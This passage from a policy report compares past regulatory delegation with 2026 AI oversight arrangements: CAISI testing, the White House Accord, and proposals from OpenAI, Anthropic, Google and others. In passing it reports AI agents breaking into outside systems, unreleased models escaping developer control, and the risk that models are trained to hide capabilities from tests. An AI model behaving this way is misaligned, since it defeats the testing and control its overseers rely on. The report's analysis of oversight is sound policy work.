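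| Banks' trading models | Basel Committee, after banks asked | Banks' existing use of models, then daily results | Preset rule | Quarterly checks | Yes, the extra capital depends on the past year's exceptions |
| Banks' credit models | Basel Committee | Parallel calculations of capital, then set dates | Disaster (financial crisis) | 13 years, until the 2017 standards | No, and American regulators propose to remove the models |
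| SEC programme for investment banks | SEC | Inspections, which were unfinished for four of the five firms | Disaster (financial crisis) | 4 years | No |
| American auditors | The profession, which already policed itself | No government test | Scandal (Enron and WorldCom) | 25 years from the start of peer review | Mostly no, though the new board has begun to loosen its rules |
| English building control | Parliament and ministers | No test of performance | Disaster (Grenfell Tower) | 38 years | No, for higher-risk buildings |
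| Boeing's certificates | FAA | Experience as a delegate at first, then eight months of comparable findings | Disaster for the 737 MAX, production problems for the 787 | 10 years from Boeing's switch to ODA | Yes, fully in July 2026 |

Only the trading models had a preset trigger for taking authority back, and they had unusually good data for one. Most of the other take-backs followed a disaster or scandal, but the FAA withdrew Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates for the 787 over production quality, without waiting for a crash. Supervisors can act on early evidence, but in these cases they seldom used it to take back much authority.

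The time between delegating a power and taking it back doesn't measure how quickly supervisors responded to problems. The SEC imposed its order on the NASD about two years after Christie and Schultz's study, and Parliament acted five years after the Grenfell fire. If a power stays delegated for a long time, the delegate may have done well, or nobody may have been checking.

Industry helped shape the terms in several cases, most clearly for the NASD, NERC and banks' trading models, but that alone doesn't establish capture. The table better supports a simpler criticism, which is that governments rarely required a delegate to show, with evidence it didn't control, that it had done the previous stage well. The record therefore mostly shows what happens when staged delegation lacks that requirement.

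### Which delegations get investigated

These cases may also make delegation look worse than it is, because governments tend to investigate delegates that fail, not those that do their work properly. The inquiries into the 737 MAX, Bear Stearns and Grenfell Tower all followed disasters.

This selection bias makes it hard to tell whether staging helps. Suppose 50 governments delegate in stages and ten delegate all at once, and five in each group suffer a disaster. The disaster rate would be 10 percent with staging and 50 percent without it. But someone who read only the reports on disasters would find five from each group and might conclude that staging makes no difference.

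The bias can also hide successful threats. In the first row of the worked example, the firm complies, so the supervisor never has to take back oversight. There would be no withdrawal on record, just as there would be none if a captured supervisor ignored every violation.

Some apparent successes are failures that nobody has noticed yet. The NASD's pricing convention looked like normal business until two economists studied the quotes, and Gujarat's audits looked reassuring until someone rechecked them. Counting every delegation without a scandal as a success would introduce the opposite bias, overstating how often delegation works.

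King and Lenox's work on chemical companies and Behn and colleagues' work on German banks avoid much of this problem because they measure all firms, or a sample chosen without regard to failure. Their results, like Gujarat's, suggest that favorable self-reports and client-paid checks deserve suspicion even where no disaster has occurred. But none of these studies compares delegation in stages with delegation all at once, or with a government agency doing the same work.

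A supervisor with many similar firms could choose at random which ones advance to the next stage first, then compare them with the rest. Inspectors whom the firms don't pay would check both groups without warning. The FAA has no company similar enough to Boeing for such a comparison, so it would have to rely on unannounced checks of Boeing before and after each transfer of oversight.

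## AI oversight since 2023: what has been left to the companies

Frontier AI developers were testing their own models, and deciding what to do about the results, before any government had people who could check them. The FAA, by contrast, certified airliners itself before it let Boeing's employees do part of the work. The closest precedent for AI is the New York Stock Exchange, which had long governed its own members when Congress gave the SEC authority over it in 1934.

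Before a government in this position can hand over oversight tasks in stages, it has to take some on, either by law or with the companies' consent. Since 2023 the US federal government has relied mostly on consent, while several states and the European Union have passed laws.

### Promises and company frameworks

President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies in July and September 2023. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models before release and to let outsiders do some of the testing. The law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) treats these commitments as forerunners of the accord that six companies signed with President Trump three years later.

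In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, which develops and shares safety practices. No agency supervises it and no developer has to join, so it isn't a self-regulatory organization like FINRA.

Developers then began to publish safety frameworks, which list capabilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping an amateur build a biological weapon. Each framework describes how the company will test for these capabilities and what safeguards it will add if a model has them. This process resembles a stage gate, except that the company itself sets the threshold, runs the test and decides whether the model has passed.

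At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, developers signed further pledges. Fortune (2024) reported that critics had called the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in England, "worthy but toothless". After Bletchley, some participants wrote an open letter objecting to the companies' outsize role in pushing for rules on their own industry. They argued that experience showed enforceable mandates work better than voluntary measures. Responsible Care and the electricity standards before 2007 support this argument. INPO is a partial exception, but an insurer and a federal regulator backed it.

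In February 2026 Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It needed nobody's permission, and there was no supervisor to object. A company can have a respectable reason for such a change, since a developer that pauses alone may lose ground to less careful rivals. But a supervisor can't rely on a commitment that the company is free to change.

### Government testing by invitation

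The federal government's main testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it and shifted its focus toward standards and national security. Since 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic have given it models to test before release. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to do the same, The Next Web reported.

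By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations with fewer than 200 staff. Developers often supply models with weakened safeguards so that evaluators can test whether the models could help someone design a biological weapon or automate a cyberattack. CAISI therefore produces its own evidence, whereas the SEC's 13 monitors of investment banks mostly did not.

CAISI can't act on that evidence. It can't demand documents or delay a release. No statute requires companies to submit models, and they can withdraw from the agreements at any time. The Next Web suggests that companies cooperate partly to avoid legislation, and that the administration's stated preference for light regulation makes legislation a weaker threat. The stock exchanges behaved similarly in the 1930s, when they began to reorganize only after Douglas showed he was willing to regulate them himself.

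CAISI also depends on the industry for staff. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, gave up valuable stock to become its director. The White House pushed him out after four days, reportedly because of his connection to Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute. Excluding former employees of AI companies might reduce the risk of cultural capture, but it would also rule out many of the people who understand the models best.

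Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, doubt that the president could make testing compulsory without new legislation. The most likely legal basis is the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct industry for national defense. Biden used it in 2023 to require AI model testing, under an order that Trump rescinded in 2025. The act's main powers let the government make companies accept and prioritize defense contracts, pay them to produce critical materials, and collect information about the country's industrial base. Ball and Frazier conclude that none of these powers easily covers forcing a company to hand over a model.

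They instead propose a voluntary test two or three weeks before a model's release. If CAISI found that the model would expose important systems to attack, it would tell the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency for civilian cyber defense. CISA could then use an existing emergency fund to help hospitals, local governments and others prepare, provided its director found that a significant incident was likely and imminent.

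Ball and Frazier expect companies to agree because cooperation is their best chance of avoiding a compulsory scheme. This is a practical argument for starting quickly with the powers agencies already have. But the wish to avoid a compulsory scheme also gives companies a reason to cooperate just enough to prevent a law, which would leave them in control of how far the testing goes.

The government has other ways to put pressure on developers. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software, and gave access only to selected partners. The White House opposed the company's plan to add more. In a separate dispute, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The National Security Agency, which is part of the same department,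 used Mythos despite the designation.

These episodes show a government with considerable influence over a company's decisions, which doesn't look like capture by industry. But the government has no published criteria for using that influence, so a developer can't tell what conduct would bring a restriction or what would end one. The pressure therefore gives developers little guidance on safety, and they may learn that good relations with the White House matter more than safety does.

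### The June 2026 order

Trump planned to sign an executive order on government review of frontier models on 21 May, but postponed it. According to Newsday (2026), he worried that such a policy could weaken America's technological lead. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, writes that the change reportedly followed calls from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders.

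He signed a narrower order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days and help choose the trusted partners that will receive it early. The order expressly rules out using these provisions to require a licence or advance approval for new models.

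Under the order's wording, the government gets access to a model before the developer releases it to "other trusted partners", which could be well before the public gets it. A company could keep changing the model after the government's test. Newsday instead described the government's access as lasting up to a month before public release.

BGR Group, a lobbying firm, reports in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that the May draft would have allowed up to 90 days of access and that some industry officials had pushed for 14. The industry's effort to shape the terms is therefore fairly well documented. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, a charge of capture would also need evidence that 30 days is too short to serve the public interest. Ball and Frazier, who support testing, suggested less than 30 days.

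The order also puts the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge of the work, although CAISI has the most relevant experience. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent department, is among the offices they consult. BGR Group notes that the May draft had left the commerce secretary out of the consultations. The classified test covers only cyber abilities, so any government testing for biological risks still depends on agreements like CAISI's.

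*The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, a blog post (Goryachev, 2026), reports that the White House reviewed the finished framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 3 and 4 August. A month later the government still hadn't published it. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 organizations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress, asked Trump to release it. They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret but wanted to see the standards, requirements and structure.

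The letter warned that a framework shared only with the largest companies could enable regulatory capture and entrench their models. Stigler's theory would predict the same, because a small developer can't prepare for requirements it has never seen, while its largest rivals have discussed them at the White House. The case for keeping the test itself classified is stronger, because a company that had seen the questions could train a model to do well on them or to hide its capabilities.

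### Duties under state and European law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The company writes the framework and does the testing, but if it breaks the framework, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

California's SB 53 is close to the enforced self-regulation that Braithwaite proposed in 1982, but it leaves out an important requirement, that an agency approve a company's rules before they take effect. A developer can therefore adopt a weak framework and comply with it. It can also weaken the framework later if it publishes the change and its reasons. SB 53 would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause, though it does make such changes visible.

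New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes broadly similar duties to publish a framework and report incidents. Illinois has gone further by requiring safety audits in SB 315. California has also adopted two laws on auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, which Crowell & Moring describe as creating a process for validating AI auditors. The state would check the private auditors who examine the companies.

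Validation can keep out incompetent auditors, but it doesn't remove the incentive to please clients, as Gujarat's licensed auditors showed. That incentive would grow if a state gave legal protection to companies that passed a private audit. A developer would then be paying for a defense in court as well as a certificate, so a lenient auditor would be more valuable to it.

These state laws may not last. The Next Web reports that the Trump administration has prioritized overriding state AI regulation with federal policy.

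The European Union has given a public authority the most power. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, test a model itself or through appointed experts, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher.

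Companies still do most of the work under the Act, since they run the routine tests and first judge whether they comply. But unlike CAISI's role, the Commission's doesn't end if a developer withdraws from an agreement. It is unclear whether the Commission will use its new powers; the SEC hardly ever used its early power to alter the stock exchanges' rules.

### The White House Accord, layer by layer

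On 29 September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft had agreed to CAISI's testing in May, so the voluntary arrangements cover different sets of companies.

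The Accord is one page long and describes four layers of controls. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of its wording.

The base layer is internal controls. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The Accord names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and asks companies to keep their models from hacking into systems "in unintended ways". Companies thus do the testing and decide what the controls should be.

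An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. Its position resembles that of Boeing's certification unit, whose members feared retaliation if they contradicted the company. Boeing's unit worked under an FAA office, but the Accord names no agency that a company's team could turn to if managers overruled it.

The company must also work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended". That is a narrower question than whether the controls are good enough. If a company intended its controls to catch only crude attempts at hacking, an auditor could truthfully report that they worked as intended. The chemical industry's move to outside verification had the same weakness.

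The Accord does not specify who the auditors will be or what they must test, as National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out. It also has no government-appointed auditor or common method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can therefore choose who checks it, as English builders do.

The top layer is an independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from the internal team and the auditor and makes sure that managers deal with the problems they raise. Sarbanes-Oxley gave a similar committee responsibility for a company's financial auditor. This arrangement suits accounts better than AI safety, because shareholders are the main victims of false accounts and directors are supposed to protect shareholders. If a model attacks another company's computers, most of the harm may fall on people the directors don't represent.

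The signatories will also meet regularly to set standards and best practices, so the industry will write rules as well. Crowell & Moring warn that this could raise antitrust concerns, and note that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. The American Petroleum Institute's experience also suggests that the signatories may agree on standards that nearly all of them already meet.

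Nobody can enforce the Accord, because it sets no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance, although Trump called it "morally binding". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, note that the text allows for the four steps to be made law later. The Accord gives no test for deciding when to do so. At the signing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

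*Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had already committed to independent evaluators before the meeting. The administration's position changed more. Its officials had distrusted the groups best placed to evaluate models, partly because many had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favor slower AI development. With the Accord, the president approved outside evaluation, which may make it easier for Congress to require it later.

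### Deadlines and the Super Intelligence Force

The Accord set no dates, but the White House announced some after officials met the signatories on 3 December. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They are to announce a process for introducing internal controls by the same day. They committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027, and "will aim to" have their board committees meet by then to review compliance.

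Outsiders can use these dates to check whether a company has an auditor and a committee, but not whether either is any good. The order of the dates is also awkward, because companies are to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. An auditor could use that month to criticize a weak draft, but a company could also write standards that its auditor already expects it to pass.

The officials at the meeting belonged to the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October. (He has told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the group. Its other leaders include Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and senior officials from the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. It has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's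 risks and opportunities.

Clayton has described a firmer role for government than Trump's praise for "self-policing" implied. According to MeriTalk (2026), he said in October that the public wants to know that the government is "the cop on the beat". He told developers that they are responsible if their products hack into websites, and said the Force was considering mandatory incident reports. He also said the government had to make sure the Accord's commitments led to action. For now, the Force can recommend rules but cannot impose them itself.

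Existing law may allow some enforcement in the meantime. The Force is studying how current liability rules apply to AI companies, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The FTC is investigating several developers for possible unfair or deceptive practices. If a company publicly promised an independent audit and then hid a bad result, the FTC might treat the promise as deceptive, which would give the Accord some indirect legal force. But Ferguson has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep competitors out, the kind of regulation Stigler described.

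### Who holds each task

The table divides these arrangements by the four tasks of oversight. It leaves out California's auditor laws, which regulate the checkers.

| Arrangement | Writing the rules | Testing | Finding compliance | Punishing violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments of 2023 | Companies and the White House | Companies, with some outside testers | Companies | Nobody |
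| Company frameworks | Each company | Each company, sometimes with outside testers | Each company | Nobody, unless a law makes the framework binding |
| CAISI agreements | CAISI and the companies | CAISI, in addition to the companies | Nobody, since CAISI doesn't approve releases | Nobody |
| Order of June 2026 | Federal agencies, which design the framework with developers | Federal agencies, if the company consents | The NSA decides which models are covered, but nobody approves releases | Nobody |
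| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | States set duties, companies write frameworks | Companies | Companies first, with audits in Illinois, then the state | States |
| EU AI Act | The EU | Companies, and the Commission if it chooses | Companies first, then the Commission | The Commission |
| White House Accord | Companies | Companies | Internal team, external auditor and board committee | Nobody |

In the federal rows, the government appears mainly under testing. It never had the task of approving models, so it has no authority to take back if a developer does its part badly. It would need a new law, and in the electricity industry it took a major blackout to bring one about.

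Voluntary testing could still make a later law work better, because CAISI's staff are learning to evaluate frontier models by doing it. English local authorities lost this kind of practice as inspectors left and private companies took over the work. CAISI's staff can keep learning only while developers continue to supply the models.

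## Proposals of 2026 for sharing AI oversight with industry

In June 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each published a plan for federal oversight of frontier AI. Oversight without fixed rules disrupted two of these companies that summer. On 12 June Anthropic shut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most capable models, after the Commerce Department imposed export controls on them. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted, hoping to avoid the same treatment, as Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported.

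Most of the plans that followed have stages, but the stages run in the opposite direction from Boeing's. AI companies already handle most oversight tasks, and the plans would add outside control as testers and standards improve. Moving to the next stage therefore depends on the readiness of the supervisor or its methods instead of the company's, and a company that prefers to stay at an early stage can argue that the supervisor isn't ready.

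### OpenAI's public tester without a veto

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) builds on duties that California, New York and Illinois have put into law. Under the proposal, Congress would require large developers to assess severe risks, publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and hire an outside auditor every year. Congress would also make CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, a permanent institution with its own funding, faster hiring and access to classified computers.

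Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it for testing before public release. Such tests are voluntary today. CAISI could only recommend changes, and the developer would still decide whether to release the model, but it would have to publish the findings and its own response.

Publication would give the findings some force, since a company that ignored CAISI's advice would have to explain itself in public. The heads of nuclear utilities similarly had to explain bad grades to their peers, though they also had an insurer and a federal regulator to fear. OpenAI also proposes barring federal agencies from using models that haven't gone through a recognized evaluation, which would add some commercial pressure. But the ban as written depends on whether a model was evaluated, so it wouldn't necessarily exclude one that did badly.

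OpenAI also wants a legal deadline for each evaluation. If CAISI missed it for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. This protects companies from a slow agency, which matters when a competitor may release a similar model within weeks. But someone could weaken the check by cutting CAISI's budget, without changing the law. The SEC recently cut the audit board's budget without a new law.

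Under OpenAI's plan, compulsory testing waits until CAISI is ready, but the plan leaves policymakers to judge readiness and proposes no criteria for it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that the plan's obligations must happen in sequence and depend on prerequisites it doesn't state. The plan's evaluations, audits and comparable reports all rely on methods that don't exist yet. A developer could therefore support compulsory testing in principle while opposing every attempt to begin it as premature. There is no evidence that OpenAI intends this, and an unprepared agency might well run worthless tests, but the plan sets no date by which testing must start.

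### Anthropic's framework and its draft bill

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) relies more on private evaluators and offers more ways to stop a model. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to start engaging independent evaluators regularly within six months of the law's enactment. An evaluator would read the company's unredacted risk report, get access to its most capable models, and publish a review that said whether it disagreed with the company's main claims.

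Anthropic recognizes that companies may shop for a lenient evaluator. It suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones at random, particularly in high-stakes cases, and that evaluators be paid from public money or a common industry fund. Random assignment and central payment were two of the four reforms in the Gujarat experiment. The framework doesn't include the other two, unannounced back-checks and pay for accuracy, but it calls for a government agency that could eventually do the evaluators' work itself, which would make back-checks possible.

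On blocking releases, Anthropic gives policymakers options instead of one recommendation. An agency could act in four situations:

- The company had not completed or published its required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a stake in the outcome.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The company or the evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe that existing safeguards did not remove.

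The agency could then fine the company, bar it from releasing further models until it corrected the violation, or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. To prevent overreach, policymakers could forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of risk. Under that rule, a lenient evaluator and an overconfident company could together keep the agency from acting against a model, however dangerous its own staff thought it was. The agency could only challenge the evaluator's qualifications, independence or access.

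In October Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, but only if the model was foreseeably and imminently likely to cause over $1 billion in damage or leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that no other federal agency could suspend a model.

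Lawyers at Baker Botts point out that none of the incidents the labs have disclosed caused damage on this scale. The test concerns future harm, so a record of small incidents wouldn't prevent an order, but Commerce would have to persuade a judge that something unprecedented was about to happen. Anthropic has an understandable reason to want a judge involved, since Commerce forced it to switch off two models in June. But the requirement differs greatly from what its chief executive, Amodei, had called for. In July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described him as wanting a federal agency, like the FAA, that could block a release immediately from its first day.

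The draft's rules for evaluators are also weaker than the framework's. Evaluators would register with Commerce and report any imminent risk within 72 hours, and labs could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. But *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the journalist Shakeel Hashim found no standards or licensing for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. The panel on English building control found similar competition among private inspectors.

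Bullock also called the draft "pretty reasonable" and "more than other frontier labs have done". That is fair, since OpenAI's plan wouldn't let anyone block a release.

The draft would override state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. In June, Anthropic wrote that Congress should override state law only if the federal regime at least matched the strongest measures in Anthropic's own framework. The draft arguably does not meet that condition, because one of the framework's options lets an agency impose remedies without going to court first. Anthropic has told lawmakers it will rewrite the wording on state law, which it called "not precise enough".

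### Private regulators on the FINRA model

Google and Demis Hassabis, who heads its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, both want a private regulator under federal supervision. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) calls it a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. Industry would fund it, and a department such as Commerce, Treasury or Energy would supervise it. The board would include independent directors and industry representatives, but Google doesn't say how many of each or who would choose them.

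Google's plan has two stages. In the first, an outside auditor would check each year whether a company had followed its own safety framework, and the company would attest that it had before releasing a significantly new model. In the second, the FARO could require audits of the models themselves, once it had adopted technical standards. The first stage has the same weakness as the Accord, because a company can faithfully follow a poor framework.

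Companies could also respond to the auditor's findings and plan corrections before the auditor finished the report, which would go to the FARO in confidence. This would encourage cooperation and protect sensitive security details. But as with INPO's grades, outsiders could not judge whether the audits were working.

Google lists the PCAOB, the board that inspects auditors, among its examples of industry-backed regulators. The board is an odd precedent because Congress created it to replace the profession's self-regulation.

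Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* puts model testing first. The standards body he proposes would write the tests and run them with federal agencies and national laboratories. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the testing had proved "effective and robust", models would have to pass before being deployed in the United States. Industry would provide most of the funding. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted most board members to be independent and hoped to have the body running before the end of the year.

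Hassabis's plan moves from voluntary to mandatory oversight more clearly than any other. But he doesn't say who would decide whether the tests had proved effective, or by what measure. If the board decided, the companies that fund the body would have a say in when their own participation became compulsory. Results from the voluntary period could also be misleading, because a developer with something to hide could decline to take part.

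He does address one way of gaming the tests. Developers would help design them at first, but the body would later build its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

In July the journalists Eastland and Cook reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan inside the administration. A new independent regulator would report to the SEC, and the AI and financial industries would have a larger role in setting safety standards. It was unclear what tests the regulator would require, who would fund it or what the SEC would do. Trump had not yet reviewed the plan.

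Bessent's plan comes closest to a real transfer of oversight from government to industry, because it would replace decisions that Commerce was then making itself. The plan was partly an attempt to appease companies that had objected to those decisions, which is a good reason to examine its terms closely. But the companies had a legitimate complaint, since the government had no consistent procedure.

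The plan appears to have lost support since then. Around the time of the Accord, Trump rejected new federal rules and praised self-regulation, and Bessent told Axios that the labs should regulate themselves, according to the Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad (*وزير الخزانة الأمريكي*).

| Proposal | Who writes the rules | Who tests | Who pays | Who appoints the board | Who can block a release | Who can take authority back |
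|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | Congress sets duties, CAISI sets standards, companies write frameworks | Companies, CAISI and certified assessors | Congress funds CAISI, companies hire auditors | No board | Nobody | Not stated |
| Anthropic's framework | Congress and an agency set duties, companies write frameworks | Companies and independent evaluators, perhaps later an agency | Public money or an industry fund suggested for evaluators | No board | An agency or a court, depending on the option | An agency or court could bar further releases until the company corrects a violation |
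| Anthropic's draft bill | Congress sets duties, companies write frameworks | Companies and registered evaluators | Companies may pay evaluators | No board | A federal judge, if Commerce asks | A judge could suspend a model, but evaluators would keep their role |
| Google's FARO | The FARO, under a supervising agency | Companies, with outside auditors | Industry | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
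| Hassabis's standards body | The body | The body, with agencies and national laboratories | Mostly industry | Not stated | The body's tests, once compulsory | Not stated |
| Bessent's plan | The regulator, with the AI and financial industries | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear, though the regulator would report to the SEC |

### Designs from outside the companies

Thomas proposed a FINRA for AI in April, before Google or Hassabis did. He complains that the later proposals don't explain what happens when a developer breaks a rule or disputes a decision. His design for a self-regulatory organization (SRO) is more detailed, and relies mainly on the board to prevent capture. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. Member companies would elect the industry's governors together, so no company would own a seat. A new governor would need majority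 support from both groups, and the supervising agency could veto the choice.

That last rule could undermine the first. If industry governors can reject any independent candidate, they can keep out the people most likely to oppose them. Thomas wants independent governors whom the industry respects, but the industry might have less respect for a candidate known to be tough. The agency's veto would not help much, because it could only remove names from a list that the industry governors had already approved.

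The powers Thomas proposes for the supervisor look more reliable. He would build the supervisor around CAISI and keep it in the Commerce Department. It could require the SRO to write a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write the rule itself if the SRO's response was inadequate. It could also enforce rules directly against developers and punish the SRO for neglecting its duties. Thomas expects the SRO to act first to avoid losing the initiative, much as the New York Stock Exchange gave way over floor trading after the SEC proposed a federal rule.

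The SRO would fund this work through a levy on companies that supply computing power, with upper and lower limits set in law. These companies would pass the cost on to everyone who uses AI, which would make the SRO less dependent on any single developer. Thomas estimates that good engineers cost about $1 million a year each and doubts that Congress would ever let a normal agency pay that much.

Thomas would also have each developer name safety officers, who would form a committee with direct access to the SRO's board. Those who sign off on evaluations might need a licence from the SRO. An officer under pressure from managers would then have somewhere else to turn and a credential to take to another employer. Boeing's designees had neither protection. However, a licence can also give the SRO power over people who criticize it.

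Thomas also argues that developers will support enforcement because each wants its rivals scrutinized. This is plausible where the rules burden some companies more than others. But the NASD's member dealers shared an interest in wide spreads, and they pressured the few who narrowed theirs. AI developers might likewise share an interest in tests that none of them would fail.

The Cato Institute thinks a single body with so many functions would attract ever closer federal control. Cato proposes that Congress charter several private evaluation bodies, each overseen by an agency that already has expertise in the relevant risk. One for cybersecurity might answer to CISA and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would decide which models count as frontier models and set a minimum standard for evaluating them. The private bodies would test and audit, but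 any decision to punish a developer or block a release would be made by a federal agency or promptly reviewed by one before it took effect.

Cato proposes to limit capture by having evaluators audit one another and publish their performance, which should expose a lenient one. It admits that developers might look for the least demanding evaluator and that standards could fall as a result, so it wants the federal minimum. The scheme also fits some risks better than others. No existing agency is an obvious choice to oversee the risk that a model escapes its developer's control, although several of the incidents that made oversight urgent in 2026 were of that kind.

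Hadfield and Clark would go further than Cato by making private regulators compete for companies' business. They rely on government licences and audits to prevent capture. Auditors could judge a regulator's work on a common harm by counting cases. But for a catastrophe that has never happened, careless and careful regulators would have the same clean record for years, and the careless ones might charge less.

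### Which plans specify a take-back

A complete take-back clause would specify who can withdraw authority, what conduct triggers withdrawal, and what the delegate must do to regain it. None of the proposals specifies all three for the oversight tasks themselves.

Anthropic's framework comes closest. It lists the violations that would allow an agency to act, and a bar on new releases would end when the company corrected them. But the bar would only restrict releases, and the company and its evaluators would still assess risk. The framework suggests that a government agency might one day replace private evaluators, but it does not specify which failures by the evaluators would lead to that. The draft bill keeps a trigger for suspending a model, but the versions described in news reports have no procedure for removing an evaluator that missed a danger.

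Thomas's supervisor could take over part of the self-regulatory organisation's (SRO's) work by writing a rule the SRO had failed to write and bringing cases it had neglected. The deadline for a requested rule is a fairly clear trigger, but he doesn't say how much neglected enforcement would justify stepping in, or how the SRO would recover its role. Cato would have agencies intervene when an evaluator repeatedly failed to detect significant risks, but doesn't say how many failures that would take. Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, authority could also be taken back by revoking a private regulator's licence, a threat that would be more convincing if other private regulators were ready to take on its companies.

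OpenAI, Google and Hassabis don't specify a way for government to take back oversight from industry. Hassabis says that controls could be "ratcheted up" if the situation became serious enough, but he doesn't say who would decide. The supervising agency in Google's proposal might be able to veto rules, since Google describes the examples it draws on as working that way. A veto can stop a bad rule, but it doesn't let the agency test an AI model that auditors have wrongly approved.

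OpenAI's plan would do more to keep the supervisor able to resume a task. It would fund a public body that tests every covered model, so officials would stay in practice. Thomas would also have his supervisor test models before release. Google would let national security agencies keep their early access to models with advanced cyber capabilities, but it doesn't otherwise require the FARO's supervisor to test anything.

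### Two objections to industry's role

On 16 September, 20 organizations wrote to Senate leaders that government, not AI companies, must set binding safety standards for advanced AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter, whose signatories included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies. They argued that companies had not been fully open about incidents in which unreleased models escaped control, and that voluntary transparency lets companies decide how much to disclose. They also asked Congress to preserve states' right to go beyond federal standards.

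This would make rule-writing a reserved function, but not testing. The letter calls for compulsory independent audits and doesn't rule out private auditors. Google's FARO would therefore not meet the letter's main demand, while Cato's scheme might if the government's minimum standards were strict enough. The letter doesn't explain how officials would acquire the expertise to write such standards, and the need for that expertise is the companies' best argument for involving industry.

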